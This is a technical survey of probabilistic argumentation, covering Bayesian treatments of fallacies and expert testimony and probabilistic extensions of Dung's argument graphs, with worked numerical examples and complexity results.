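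- h is the probability, before the test, that the drug is toxic.
- l is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a toxic effect if the drug is toxic.
- n is the test's specificity, the probability that it finds none if the drug is not toxic.

A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the drug is not toxic and the test correctly finds nothing, which has probability n(1 − h), or the drug is toxic and the test misses it, which has probability (1 − l)h. Dividing the probability of a correct clean result by the probability of any clean result gives:

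P(not toxic | no finding) = n(1 − h) / (n(1 − h) + (1 − l)h)

With h = 0.5, l = 0.8 and n = 0.9, the probability that the drug is not toxic when the test finds no toxic effect is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the test finds a toxic effect, the probability that the drug is toxic is lh / (lh + (1 − n)(1 − h)), which is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. The negative argument is a little weaker than the positive one, but it is still a good argument.

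When h is 0.5, the positive argument is stronger whenever specificity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Hahn and colleagues say that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions. The starting probability also matters. If only one drug in ten is toxic, a clean result makes it 98% probable that the drug is not toxic, while a positive result makes it only 47% probable that the drug is toxic. The positive argument still has more force, because its likelihood ratio is 8 compared with 4.5 for the clean result, but the negative argument leaves the listener more certain.

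The Bayesian calculation accounts for the trial's quality through its sensitivity. In Dung's framework, the drug graph was the same whether 3% or 60% of the patients dropped out. In the Bayesian calculation, sensitivity might fall from 0.8 to 0.3 if many patients left because they felt ill. A clean result would then raise the probability that the drug is safe from 0.5 to 0.56, instead of to 0.82. If nobody has run a trial, "no toxic effect was found" is true whether or not the drug is toxic, so the probability stays at 0.5. Two clean trials with a sensitivity of 0.8 and independent errors would raise it to 0.95.

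"Ghosts exist, since no one has disproved them" resembles the drug argument but gives its conclusion almost no support. The test here is a search for a disproof, and its sensitivity is the probability that somebody would have found one by now if there were no ghosts. We can hardly imagine what a disproof would look like, so suppose the sensitivity is 0.05. If ghosts exist, nobody can have disproved them. The likelihood ratio in favour of ghosts is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Somebody who started with a belief of 1 in 1,000 should stay at about 1 in 1,000, and somebody who started at 0.5 should only reach 0.51. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) describe such textbook examples as weak rather than unsound in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*.

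An argument can reasonably move from the absence of a denial to the existence of something when the records are nearly complete, so this form is not in itself why the ghost argument fails. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it shows that he is coming if everybody has. In between, the strength of the evidence depends on the share of people who have replied. Suppose that Smith was as likely to come as not, and that 90% of people have replied, whatever their answer. He is then ten times as likely not to have declined if he is coming as if he isn't, which raises the probability that he is coming from 0.5 to 0.91.

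### Slippery slopes and circles

In a slippery slope argument, someone warns that a harmless-looking step will lead to something bad. To judge these arguments, Hahn and Oaksford add utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. The argument that banning private automatic weapons is the first step to a communist state is weak because the outcome is so improbable. The argument that legalising cannabis will make people listen to more reggae is weak because hardly anybody would mind if they did. The argument that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use is stronger if the increase is reasonably probable.

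Surprisingly, some circular arguments are good. Someone who argues that God exists because the Bible says so, and trusts the Bible because it is God's word, has assumed the conclusion. A physicist does the same by arguing that electrons exist because a cloud chamber shows 3 cm tracks, which are the signatures of electrons. But anyone can see the tracks, and if they would be much less probable without electrons, they are evidence for electrons, even though reading them as signatures presupposes that electrons exist. The Bible's text has many other possible explanations, so for most people its likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

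Hahn and Oaksford use the electron case against the weakest-link principle that Pollock favours. The statement that the tracks are signatures of electrons implies that electrons exist, so it can't be more probable than their existence. Under the principle, a chain containing this link could therefore never raise belief in electrons, whatever the cloud chamber showed. This is a problem for the principle, at least where a premise depends on the conclusion.

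According to Hahn, by 2020 researchers had given a full probabilistic analysis of only a handful of the many fallacies in textbooks, and shorter sketches of most of the others.

### Expert testimony as a network

The critical questions for expert opinion came with no account of how much a bad answer should matter. Hahn and Hornikx describe a Bayesian network that supplies one. At its core are four nodes: the hypothesis, the expert's report of it, the expert's expertise and the expert's trustworthiness. How probable the report is depends on the other three. Adding the underlying evidence and the reports of other experts covers all six questions:

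| Node | Critical question |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? Is E an expert in the field that A is in? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E reliable? |
| Report | Does E's testimony imply A? |
| Reports from other experts | Is A consistent with what other experts say? |
| Evidence | Does evidence support A? |

This example applies the core network to the earlier case of the toxicologist who calls a food dye harmless, using invented numbers. A reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the dye is harmless, 0.9 that the toxicologist is an expert and 0.8 that she is trustworthy. A trustworthy expert would call 90% of harmless dyes and 10% of harmful dyes harmless. A trustworthy non-expert would guess, and an untrustworthy toxicologist would call every dye harmless.

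Averaged over these possibilities, the probability of the report is 0.888 if the dye is harmless and 0.312 if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is 2.8, and the reader should now be 74% confident that the dye is harmless. If the reader were certain of her expertise and trustworthiness, that confidence would be 90%. If she turned out to be untrustworthy, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's confidence would go back to 50%.

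Evidence about the dye also affects the probability that the toxicologist is trustworthy. If a laboratory later establishes that the dye is harmful, that probability falls from 0.67, its value after her report, to 0.36. In Carneades, a user can enter her unreliability as an exception, but the program does not infer it from her having been wrong.

Follow-up questions become further nodes. For example, a degree is evidence of expertise, so it matters only while the reader is unsure of her expertise. The modeller does not have to list everything that might go wrong, because the 10% chance that a trustworthy expert calls a harmful dye harmless can include mistakes made for reasons nobody has thought of.

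Hahn and Hornikx raise two further objections to Carneades. First, an exception in Carneades blocks an argument entirely, although reliability comes in degrees. Second, the distinction between assumptions and exceptions depends on there being two parties, one of whom has to produce the evidence. Someone reading the newspaper alone has no opponent, so if the toxicologist's reliability bears on the truth, this reader should consider it whether or not anyone has raised it. That seems right for a program trying to find out what is true. The distinction is still useful in a court, which also has to decide who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

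### Joining schemes with Bayesian norms

Hahn and Hornikx propose keeping argument schemes as a catalogue of the arguments people really use and the considerations that bear on each, and using probability theory to determine how those considerations combine.

Judging arguments by how far they should change belief can change which argument schemes count as distinct. Walton and colleagues list more than 60 schemes, and Hahn and Hornikx argue that several are the same inference under different names. Arguments from sign, from evidence to a hypothesis and from memory are all inferences from an observation to whatever would make it more probable.

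The appeal to popular opinion is a better example of the proposal's value, because the calculation depends on a factor that the scheme's questions omit. Walton and colleagues ask whether a large majority really accepts the claim, whether there is evidence against it, and what reason there is to think the majority is right, but not whether people made up their minds independently. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows why independence matters. If each person is right 60% of the time and all judge independently, a majority of three people is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time.

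Now suppose that each person has a 20% chance of copying an opinion leader, who is also right 60% of the time. Hahn and Hornikx take this example from Grofman and colleagues. When the leader is wrong, only 48% of the others vote correctly (0.8 × 0.6), so the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong too. However many people join, the majority is right only about 60% of the time. For the same reason, a long discussion within the group can make its verdict less reliable, although the scheme-based account treats such discussion as a point in the verdict's favour.

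Hahn and Hornikx work through three schemes and expect the same treatment to work for the rest of the catalogue. Three is a small sample, but it includes expert opinion, which is among the most common schemes and has one of the longest lists of critical questions.

### Bets and accuracy

Hahn rejects intuition as a standard, so Bayesians need another reason for beliefs to follow the laws of probability. One traditional reason is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hahn and Oaksford use it against an example of Walton's in which a small man and a large man accuse each other of assault. Walton thinks that a claim and its negation can both be plausible in such a case. Suppose it is clear that exactly one of them hit the other, and a juror assigns a probability of 0.6 to the large man being the attacker and 0.5 to the small man. The juror would therefore pay $6 for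 a ticket worth $10 if it was the large man, and $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it was the small man. The two tickets cost $11 together and only one can win, so the juror loses $1 whoever did it.

However, people can decline to bet, and the prices they would pay are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. *Probabilistic Arguments In The Epistemological Approach To Argumentation* (2010) notes that buying and selling prices usually differ, and that the value people put on money doesn't rise in proportion to the amount. The Dutch book still vividly shows that the juror's two beliefs are inconsistent, but it is less convincing as a proof that rational beliefs must be probabilities. This version also covers only beliefs held at a single moment, so it doesn't establish how to revise them given new evidence.

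The accuracy argument does without bets. It measures error by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a person's probabilities and the truth, counting 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Compare the juror's beliefs with a pair that sums to 1:

| Beliefs (large man, small man) | Error if the large man did it | Error if the small man did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
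| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whoever did it, so the juror could have been more accurate without knowing anything more about the case. Hahn reports a general result of this kind, which also covers revising beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The result depends on how one measures error. If one adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, both pairs score 0.9 if the large man did it and 1.1 if the small man did, so the advantage disappears. A good reason to prefer squares is that plain distances reward exaggeration, since somebody who is 60% sure would expect the best score by claiming to be 100% sure. But a critic could contest this further argument, and Hahn concludes only that an agent should be Bayesian if it wants to minimise inaccuracy in this sense.

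Neither argument determines what probabilities a person should start with. Someone who gives the existence of ghosts a probability of 0.99 and their non-existence 0.01 is coherent. Hahn and Oaksford reply that enough suitable data will bring different starting probabilities together, unless somebody starts from exactly 0 or 1. Many everyday disputes will never have that much data, and Hahn and Oaksford accept that reasonable people may then go on disagreeing. Even so, the two arguments provide more of a foundation than ASPIC+ has for choosing whether to judge an argument by its last rule or its weakest part.

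### Learning a conditional

Some premises don't fit Bayes' rule easily. "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" relates two events without reporting that either has happened. Hartmann and colleagues treat such a premise as a constraint on the new probabilities. As *The Bayesian Approach to Robust Argumentation Machines* summarises the method, the listener adopts the distribution that meets the constraint while diverging as little as possible from the old one. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all possible cases, where p is a case's old probability and q is its new one.

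Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 0.25 for each combination of rain or no rain with cancellation or no cancellation. If the listener then learns that the match is always cancelled when it rains, rain without cancellation must get probability 0. The distribution closest to the original gives each of the other three cases 1/3. The probability of cancellation rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which is sensible, but the probability of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Learning what the organisers do when it rains shouldn't change the probability of rain. If the match is cancelled only 90% of the time when it rains, the probability of rain falls less, to 0.41.

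The remedy is to include what the listener knows about causes. The organisers' policy doesn't affect the weather, so the modeller can add a second constraint that the probability of rain stays at 0.5. The closest distribution that satisfies both this constraint and the 90% rule gives cancellation a probability of 0.70. Minimising divergence therefore requires the modeller to judge which old beliefs the new information leaves unchanged, since the wording of the premise alone doesn't determine this.

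### Fair debate and long disputes

A listener who updates perfectly could still be taking part in a rigged debate. Pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a regulated discussion, has rules against this. For instance, participants may not prevent each other from putting forward a standpoint, and they must defend their own when challenged. Under this theory, a fallacy is a breach of the rules, and the ghost argument is one because it illegitimately shifts the burden of proof to the doubters.

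Hahn replies that the ghost argument looks just as weak when read outside any debate, and that the drug argument has the same form without seeming to shift the burden of proof unfairly. An attempt to shift the burden is illegitimate because the argument is poor, so it can't also explain why the argument is poor. But Hahn and Oaksford agree that debates need rules. If one side silences the other, the strongest argument may never be heard, and no method of weighing arguments can make up for that. Bayesian argumentation doesn't supply these rules, so a system that manages a debate needs them in addition to a way of measuring argument strength.

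The other common complaint is that most of this work deals with a single premise and a single claim. The proposal on argumentation machines concedes this but argues that Bayesian networks can handle many connected claims at once. The expert network is a small example. Hahn and Hornikx cite a large one, Kadane and Schum's reconstruction of all the evidence in the Sacco and Vanzetti trial, which also tested how much the conclusions depended on the exact probabilities.

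So the mathematics extends to long disputes, although finding defensible numbers for so many variables is a separate problem. A Bayesian network shows which variables depend on which, but not who made each argument or which arguments attacked which. Anyone who wants to follow the dispute objection by objection still needs an argument graph.

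## Attaching probabilities to argument graphs

Some AI researchers add probabilities to Dung's argument graphs to show both the attacks and the uncertainty. They do this in two main ways, and "the probability of an argument" means something different in each. In the constellations approach, it is the probability that the argument is part of the dispute. In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed, and an argument's probability is how strongly someone believes it.

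Suppose a drug company expects questions from a journalist, and an adviser says the argument about dropouts has a probability of 0.6. This could mean there is a 60% chance that the journalist has heard of the dropouts, in which case the company has to decide whether to raise the subject itself. It could also mean that the journalist knows the argument and is 60% confident in it. Then the subject has already come up, and the company needs an answer.

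### The constellations approach

An early version comes from Li, Oren and Norman, in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*. Each argument has a probability of being present, and each attack has a probability of being present if both of its arguments are. The full graph is then only one possibility among many. The others are smaller subgraphs, which contain some of the arguments and some of the attacks between them. Li and colleagues assume that arguments and attacks appear independently of each other, so the probability of a subgraph G is a product:

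P(G) = ∏ P(a) × ∏ (1 − P(b)) × ∏ P(r) × ∏ (1 − P(s))

Here a stands for each argument in G, b for each argument missing from G, r for each attack in G, and s for each attack that is missing although both of its arguments are in G. The probability that an argument x is accepted is a sum:

P(x is accepted) = Σ P(G), over every subgraph G whose extension contains x

Take the drug-trial graph again, in which C (the dropout report concerned another trial) attacks B (many patients dropped out), and B attacks A (the drug is safe). Suppose a doctor certainly knows A, knows B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.5, and would notice every attack. There are four possible graphs:

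| Arguments the doctor knows | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | {A} |
| A and C | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | {A, C} |
| A and B | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | {B} |
| A, B and C | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | {A, C} |

The grounded extension contains A in every row except the third, so A's probability of acceptance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.7. B is present with probability 0.6, but its probability of acceptance is 0.3.

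The doctor might also know both B and C without realising that they concern the same report. If the doctor has an 80% chance of making the connection, the last row's probability splits into 0.24 with C's attack and 0.06 without it. A is no longer accepted in the second case, so the probability that A is accepted falls to 0.64.

These numbers give the probability that A will survive, given what this doctor may have heard. Li and colleagues consider a speaker who is deciding whether to put an argument forward. The speaker thinks there is a 30% chance that the others know a counterargument, so the argument has a 70% chance of surviving, which the speaker can weigh against the downsides of raising it. The same method can predict whether a team will form. Each candidate is treated as an "argument" with a probability of being available, and each personal dislike that might keep somebody out is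 treated as an attack.

The approach has a serious weakness as a guide to what is true, because it gives every argument that is present full weight, however implausible. The 0.7 is therefore not the probability that the drug is safe. The figure would be the same if C were a lie that half of all doctors had heard.

### Computing the probabilities

With n uncertain arguments there are 2ⁿ possible sets of arguments, which is more than a billion for n = 30. In the drug graph, we can calculate A's probability without listing the subgraphs. A fails only if B is present and C is absent, so its probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. This shortcut fails when objections have something in common. Suppose the same report leads to a second objection, E, also present with probability 0.6, and C answers both. A is certain to survive if C is present, and survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 if C is absent,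 so its probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.58. B and E each have a probability of acceptance of 0.3, but multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 would give A only 0.49, because it ignores that C defeats both objections at once.

The general problem belongs to a class called FP^#P. The "#P" (read "sharp P") refers to counting problems, such as finding how many ways a logical formula can be made true. FP^#P contains the problems that a fast program could solve if it could look up the answer to any such counting problem in one step. For example, if every argument has a probability of 0.5 and all attacks are certain, every subgraph has the same probability, so computing an argument's probability of acceptance amounts to counting the subgraphs in which it is accepted.

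*Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) separates two tasks that earlier work had put in the same complexity class. The first is finding the probability that a given set of arguments is an extension, and the second is finding the probability that a given argument is in some extension. The counting behind the second task is generally harder because even a single subgraph may require a search for a suitable extension. This counting is still #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P, when the graph has no cycles, although Dung's ordinary extensions are easy to compute in such graphs.

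Li and colleagues avoid exact computation by sampling, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. For each trial, their program randomly decides whether each argument is present, then does the same for each attack between the arguments it has drawn. It computes the grounded extension of the result and checks whether the argument of interest is in it. The estimate is the share of trials in which it is. For an error below ε with 95% confidence, the number of trials N has to satisfy:

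N > 4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4

where p is the estimated probability. If p is 0.7, an error of 0.01 takes about 8,400 trials and an error of 0.005 about 33,600. The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the graph, although each trial takes longer in a larger one. In tests on graphs with up to 16 arguments, sampling overtook exact computation at about 13 arguments for the larger error and 15 for the smaller one.

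Exact answers are still possible for some large graphs. Popescu and Wallner use tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Their algorithm divides the graph into small overlapping groups of arguments and arranges the groups in a tree. Working up from the leaves, it builds a table for each group. The table lists the possible situations within the group, each with the total probability of everything lower in the tree that fits it. Once the algorithm has processed all the attacks on an argument, it drops that argument from the table and merges the rows that have become identical, adding their probabilities. The running time can grow exponentially with the tree-width but only polynomially with the number of arguments.

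Popescu and Wallner tested the algorithm on artificial grids, with a limit of 300 seconds. It finished every grid with a tree-width of up to 5, including some with 750 arguments. With the faster number format, it ran out of time on 8 of the 28 grids that were six arguments wide and 10 of the 28 that were seven wide. In four cases that format also gave a probability of 0 when the exact answer was slightly higher. The algorithm computes the probability that a given set is an extension, which is the first of the two tasks, so these results do not show that acceptance probabilities can be computed for graphs of the same size. Grids also may not resemble real disputes, for which Popescu and Wallner found no standard set of test cases.

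### When arguments do not appear independently

Li and colleagues call independence a "critical simplifying assumption", but it often fails, partly because some arguments are parts of others. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) describes a scientist who relies on a program running on a distant machine. The argument that the machine has no power consists of two smaller arguments, that there is no solar power and that the battery is empty, and it can't be present without both. If a modeller gives all three arguments an independent probability of 0.5, then 37.5% of the probability goes to graphs that contain the larger argument but lack at least one of its parts.

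Whether one argument is present can also depend on whether another is. A doctor is unlikely to know that the dropout report concerned another trial without having heard of the report. Suppose C is present in five out of six cases in which B is, and never without B. The probability of C is still 0.5, but the chance of B without C drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and A's probability of acceptance rises to 0.9. If instead five out of six doctors who know B do not know C, A's probability of acceptance falls to 0.5. The three original probabilities therefore only establish that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the figure of 0.7 depends on independence. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks with Marginal Probabilities* computes the highest and lowest probability that a set of arguments is an extension in this situation. The probabilities of presence may also be rough guesses, and *Research Note on Uncertain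 Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) replaces the single numbers with beta distributions, which can be narrow or wide depending on how much data there is.

A modeller who knows how the arguments depend on each other can state those dependencies directly. Alfano, Greco and colleagues, in *Conditional Probabilistic Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, allow the probability of an argument, attack or support to depend on what else is present. In their example, David has a 40% chance of coming to a party if Bob and Carl both come. Support here means a necessary condition. Bob's attendance supports Carl's because Carl will come only if Bob does.

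Alfano and colleagues also address a problem that arises when a graph has several extensions. For example, when all four arguments in the drug graph are present, including D, which contradicts C, the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B, D}. A common rule counts an argument as accepted if at least one extension contains it. Suppose D is present with probability 0.5, independently of the rest. This rule gives A 0.7 and B 0.45, which add up to 1.15 even though nobody can accept both. Alfano and colleagues instead divide the probability of each subgraph among its extensions, according to the choices needed to construct them. When all four arguments are present, the only choice is between C and D, so each extension gets half of that subgraph's probability. A then gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375, which add up to 1.

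This generality again makes computation hard. Alfano and colleagues prove that their problem is at least as hard as FP^#P, even without cycles. They also prove that no fast randomized algorithm can guarantee a small relative error, such as 1% of the true value, unless a large family of problems believed to be intractable is easy. Their own algorithm instead bounds the absolute error. It draws a subgraph and then one of its extensions, and repeats this n times, where n is (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ), rounded up. The estimate is then within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this takes 18,445 samples.

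An absolute error of 0.01 is fine when the answer is 0.7, but it is too large to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from 0. The algorithm is also fast only for the grounded extension or for graphs where no cycle contains an odd number of attacks, which excludes any graph where three arguments attack each other in a circle.

### The epistemic approach

*Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (Polberg, Hunter and Thimm, 2017) uses the example of a radio listener to show why the probability that an argument is present is not enough. The listener has followed a whole debate and knows which arguments were made, but may still doubt some of them. One speaker wants higher taxes on the rich, partly because the economy is doing badly. Another replies that World Bank data suggest the economy is improving. The listener is certain that the reply was made, but gives it little credence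 because they have found the World Bank unreliable before.

*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (Hunter and Thimm, 2014) represents such attitudes by a probability distribution over sets of arguments. An argument's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the sets that contain it. In an example from *Introduction to Probabilistic Approaches to Computational Argumentation* (Hunter, 2022), the set containing arguments A and B has a probability of 0.6, the set containing only A has 0.3, and the empty set has 0.1, so A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.6. An argument is believed if its probability is above 0.5 and disbelieved if it is below 0.5. The believed arguments make up the epistemic extension.

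Prakken asks what an argument's probability is the probability of. Here it is the probability that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows from them. This can be much lower than the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a clerk concludes from last winter's timetable that the ferry isn't running. A passenger who knows that the timetable is out of date and that a storm has stopped the ferry can reject the clerk's argument and still be sure of its conclusion.

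A reader can also use degrees of belief to discount a rumour that nobody has attacked, without inventing a counterargument. For example, a reader who thinks C is only a rumour can assign probabilities of 0.1 to C, 0.8 to B and 0.2 to A. The epistemic extension is then {B}, whereas the grounded extension is {A, C}.

### Conditions on reasonable belief

The laws of probability alone do not make attacks matter. Somebody could give 0.9 to an argument and 0.9 to its attacker without breaking them, because the distribution may put most of its weight on sets that contain both. Hunter and Thimm therefore consider extra conditions that connect the probabilities to the graph. Let Y be the argument that the ferry is not running because the clerk wrote so, and let X be the objection that the clerk was reading an old timetable. X is Y's only attacker, and a passenger believes X to degree 0.7. Four of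 the conditions are:

| Condition | Requirement | Range for P(Y) if P(X) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | P(Y) ≤ 1 − P(X) whenever X attacks Y | 0 to 0.3 |
| Rationality | If X attacks Y and P(X) > 0.5, then P(Y) ≤ 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Foundedness | P(Z) = 1 for every argument Z without attackers | 0 to 1 |
| Optimism | P(Y) ≥ 1 − the sum of the probabilities of Y's attackers | 0.3 to 1 |

Coherence sets an upper limit on belief in an attacked argument. Rationality is a weaker version that only forbids believing both an argument and its attacker. Optimism sets a lower limit, so that nobody dismisses an argument without believing some objection to it. Together, coherence and optimism fix P(Y) at 0.3.

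Foundedness doesn't limit Y, which has an attacker, but it does restrict X. If nothing attacks X, its probability must be 1, so the passenger's 0.7 violates the condition. Optimism has the same effect, since the sum over no attackers is 0. Under these two conditions, the ranges in the table therefore apply only if X has an attacker of its own, such as a colleague's statement that the timetable was current. Readers who doubt a rumour that nothing attacks would also violate both conditions. Hunter and Thimm's weaker version of foundedness requires only that nobody disbelieve an argument without attackers. That still rules out giving the rumour a probability of 0.1, so someone modelling a sceptical audience has to drop this version as well.

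In the doctor example, the values 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C are acceptable as probabilities of presence but incoherent as degrees of belief, because B attacks A and their values add up to 1.6. As degrees of belief, they also break the rationality condition, since A and B are both above 0.5.

Together, the conditions can reproduce Dung's results. In the drug graph, foundedness gives C a probability of 1, and coherence then forces B to 0. These two conditions still allow A to have a probability of 0, although its only attacker has been defeated. Optimism rules this out here because it requires P(A) ≥ 1 − 0. Hunter and Thimm therefore claim too much when they state that foundedness and coherence, with probabilities limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, yield exactly what they call complete probability functions, which copy Dung's rules for acceptance. They also show that, among the distributions that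 are both coherent and optimistic, the one with the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability) gives 1 to the arguments in the grounded extension, 0 to those the extension defeats and 0.5 to the rest.

Maximizing entropy can also fill in missing beliefs. If a reader of the drug debate says only that P(B) is 0.8, coherence limits A and C to at most 0.2 each, and the distribution with the highest entropy gives both exactly 0.2. This method doesn't work reliably with the rationality condition, because a mixture of two rational distributions can be irrational. One person might assign 1 to X and 0.4 to Y, and another 0.4 to X and 0.8 to Y. Both satisfy the condition, but averaging them gives 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, which means believing both an argument and its attacker.

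The epistemic approach is meant to describe what somebody believes and, with suitable conditions, to limit what they may believe. Its main weakness is that the beliefs have to come from elsewhere. The conditions do not determine whether 0.7 is the right degree of belief in X for the passenger, and they include no rule like Bayes' for revising it after new evidence. They also do not account for dependence between sources. If Y has two attackers with a probability of 0.4 each, coherence and optimism together allow any P(Y) from 0.2 to 0.6. If the second attacker is a copy of the first, there is only one objection, and 0.6 would be the natural answer. The conditions permit this value but do not require it, because they depend only on the separate probability of each argument. The limits they do set also need a defence, and Prakken has tested several of them on arguments with known premises and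 conclusions.

One way to obtain the probabilities is to attach them to the rules used to build the arguments. *Probabilistic Deduction* (Fan, 2022) treats each rule as a conditional probability, such as a probability of 0.8 that a student who studies hard gets good exam scores. A program then looks for a probability distribution that satisfies all the rules at once, but sometimes none exists. For example, if 90% of students study hard and 90% of those get good scores, then at least 81% of all students get good scores, so a third rule that puts the figure at 80% contradicts the first two. The method can detect such contradictions, but someone still has to supply the probability for each rule.

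### Doubting the attack itself

A listener can also believe two arguments and doubt that one attacks the other. In the radio debate, a third speaker says that government statistics show rich people moving abroad. The listener believes the statistics but does not see why they count against higher taxes. Speakers often leave premises or conclusions unstated, and listeners fill the gaps differently.

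Polberg and colleagues therefore add a second distribution, for belief in the attacks. In their version of coherence, an attacker limits belief in its target only if the probability of the attack is above 0.5. The listener can then give both the tax argument and the statistics a high probability. Conversely, if one witness says that a robber escaped by car and another says by bicycle, we can be certain that their statements conflict without believing either witness.

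In a second family of conditions, belief in an attack depends on belief in the attacking argument. This makes more sense when a program has derived the attacks from logical formulas than it does for the two witnesses. Polberg and colleagues prove that neither their extended approach nor the constellations approach includes the other as a special case.

### Epistemic graphs

Each of these conditions applies one rule to every attack in the graph. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018) lets the modeller write separate constraints for each case. A constraint compares a probability, or a sum or difference of probabilities, with a number. The modeller can combine these comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The arrows in an epistemic graph can stand for attack, support or an influence that is neither.

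Hunter has a simple example of the last kind, a dish that tastes good if it is either salty or sweet, but not if it is both. With S for "it tastes salty", W for "it tastes sweet" and G for "it tastes good", the constraints are:

- If P(S) > 0.5 and P(W) ≤ 0.5, then P(G) > 0.5.
- If P(W) > 0.5 and P(S) ≤ 0.5, then P(G) > 0.5.
- If P(S) > 0.5 and P(W) > 0.5, then P(G) ≤ 0.5.

Saltiness counts for the dish in the first case and against it in the third, so neither "support" nor "attack" is the right label for its arrow.

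Different people can also have different constraints for the same arguments. Hunter and colleagues describe two passengers, Jack and Jill, who wonder whether their train will be on time. A travel app predicts that it will, but there is talk that the train usually arrives a little late. Jill has always found the app reliable, so she expects to be on time as long as she believes the app more than the talk. This could be written as the constraint "if P(app) − P(talk) > 0, then P(on time) > 0.5". Jack has used the app on this line for a while and thinks it is useless. He is certain of what it predicts, but his constraints give the prediction no influence on his belief that the train will be on time.

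Epistemic graphs can also represent people who reason badly. In another example, a program tries to persuade Robin to stop smoking. Robin worries about any change in weight and picks two objections that contradict each other. A program that required coherence could not model someone who strongly believed both, but the modeller can leave that constraint out of an epistemic graph. If the program has collected beliefs with a questionnaire, the modeller can limit the probabilities to the available answers, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes automated reasoning easier.

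This freedom makes epistemic graphs flexible enough to describe how a particular person reasons, but a poor source of standards for reasoning. Jack's and Jill's constraints are both legitimate, and so are constraints that make trust in the app depend on the day of the week. A program can check whether a set of constraints is consistent and derive what follows from it, but it cannot check whether the constraints are sensible. Hunter and colleagues do not consider how to obtain the constraints or the probabilities, though they expect that machine learning could derive constraints from data about people's beliefs. Such constraints would show how people reason, not how they should, so Hahn's objection to intuition as a standard would apply to them too.

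### Probabilistic labellings

Riveret and colleagues provide a more general framework that can express both approaches. Researchers often describe an extension by labelling each argument "in" if it is accepted, "out" if an accepted argument defeats it, and "undecided" otherwise. In Riveret and colleagues' framework, a labelling can also show whether an argument is included in the dispute, and each labelling has a probability.

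In the original drug graph, each of the four rows in the doctor's table becomes one labelling. Adding up their probabilities gives 0.4 that B is absent, 0.3 that it is in and 0.3 that it is out. The constellations calculation gave only the 0.3 for acceptance, so it did not separate the case where the doctor has never heard of the dropouts (B is absent) from the case where the doctor has heard of them and knows the reply (B is out).

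The same framework can represent uncertainty about acceptance even when every argument is certain to be included. In the stand-off between C and D, a modeller might assign a probability of 0.6 to the labelling in which A and C are in, and 0.4 to the one in which B and D are in. Riveret and colleagues also label the statements that arguments support, which is closer to what a user of the system wants to know. They deliberately leave open whether the probabilities are frequencies or degrees of belief, so the modeller has to decide what the 0.6 means and where it comes from.

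## Degrees of support that leave room for ignorance

The name "probabilistic argumentation" also belongs to an older system, developed by the computer scientists Rolf Haenni, Jürg Kohlas and Norbert Lehmann. The modeller assigns probabilities to a few basic assumptions, such as "this witness is reliable", rather than to arguments or attacks, and states in logic what follows from those assumptions. The system then calculates the probability that the evidence proves a claim. *Possible Semantics for a Common Framework of Probabilistic Logics*, by Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, distinguishes this from the probability that the claim is true. Before there is any evidence, the probability of a proof is 0 for both the claim and its negation.

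### Support and possibility

Straßer and Michajlova (2023), in *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, give the example of a conference that will allow online attendance if there is a COVID wave in the autumn. Experts put the probability of a wave at 0.7. If there is no wave, a committee will decide on other grounds, and nobody knows what it will decide. So with probability 0.7 the evidence proves that people can attend online, and with probability 0.3 it proves nothing. Any single probability of online attendance would include a guess about the committee's decision.

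The system reports two numbers instead. The degree of support is the probability that the evidence proves the claim, here 0.7. The degree of possibility is 1 minus the support for the claim's negation. Here it is 1, because nothing proves that the conference will exclude online visitors. The 0.3 gap between them measures ignorance.

For the exact definition, take every combination of true and false assumptions. Some combinations contradict the evidence, and the system has to discard them. For a hypothesis h:

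support(h) = (P(combinations that imply h) − P(contradictory combinations)) / (1 − P(contradictory combinations))

possibility(h) = 1 − support(not h)

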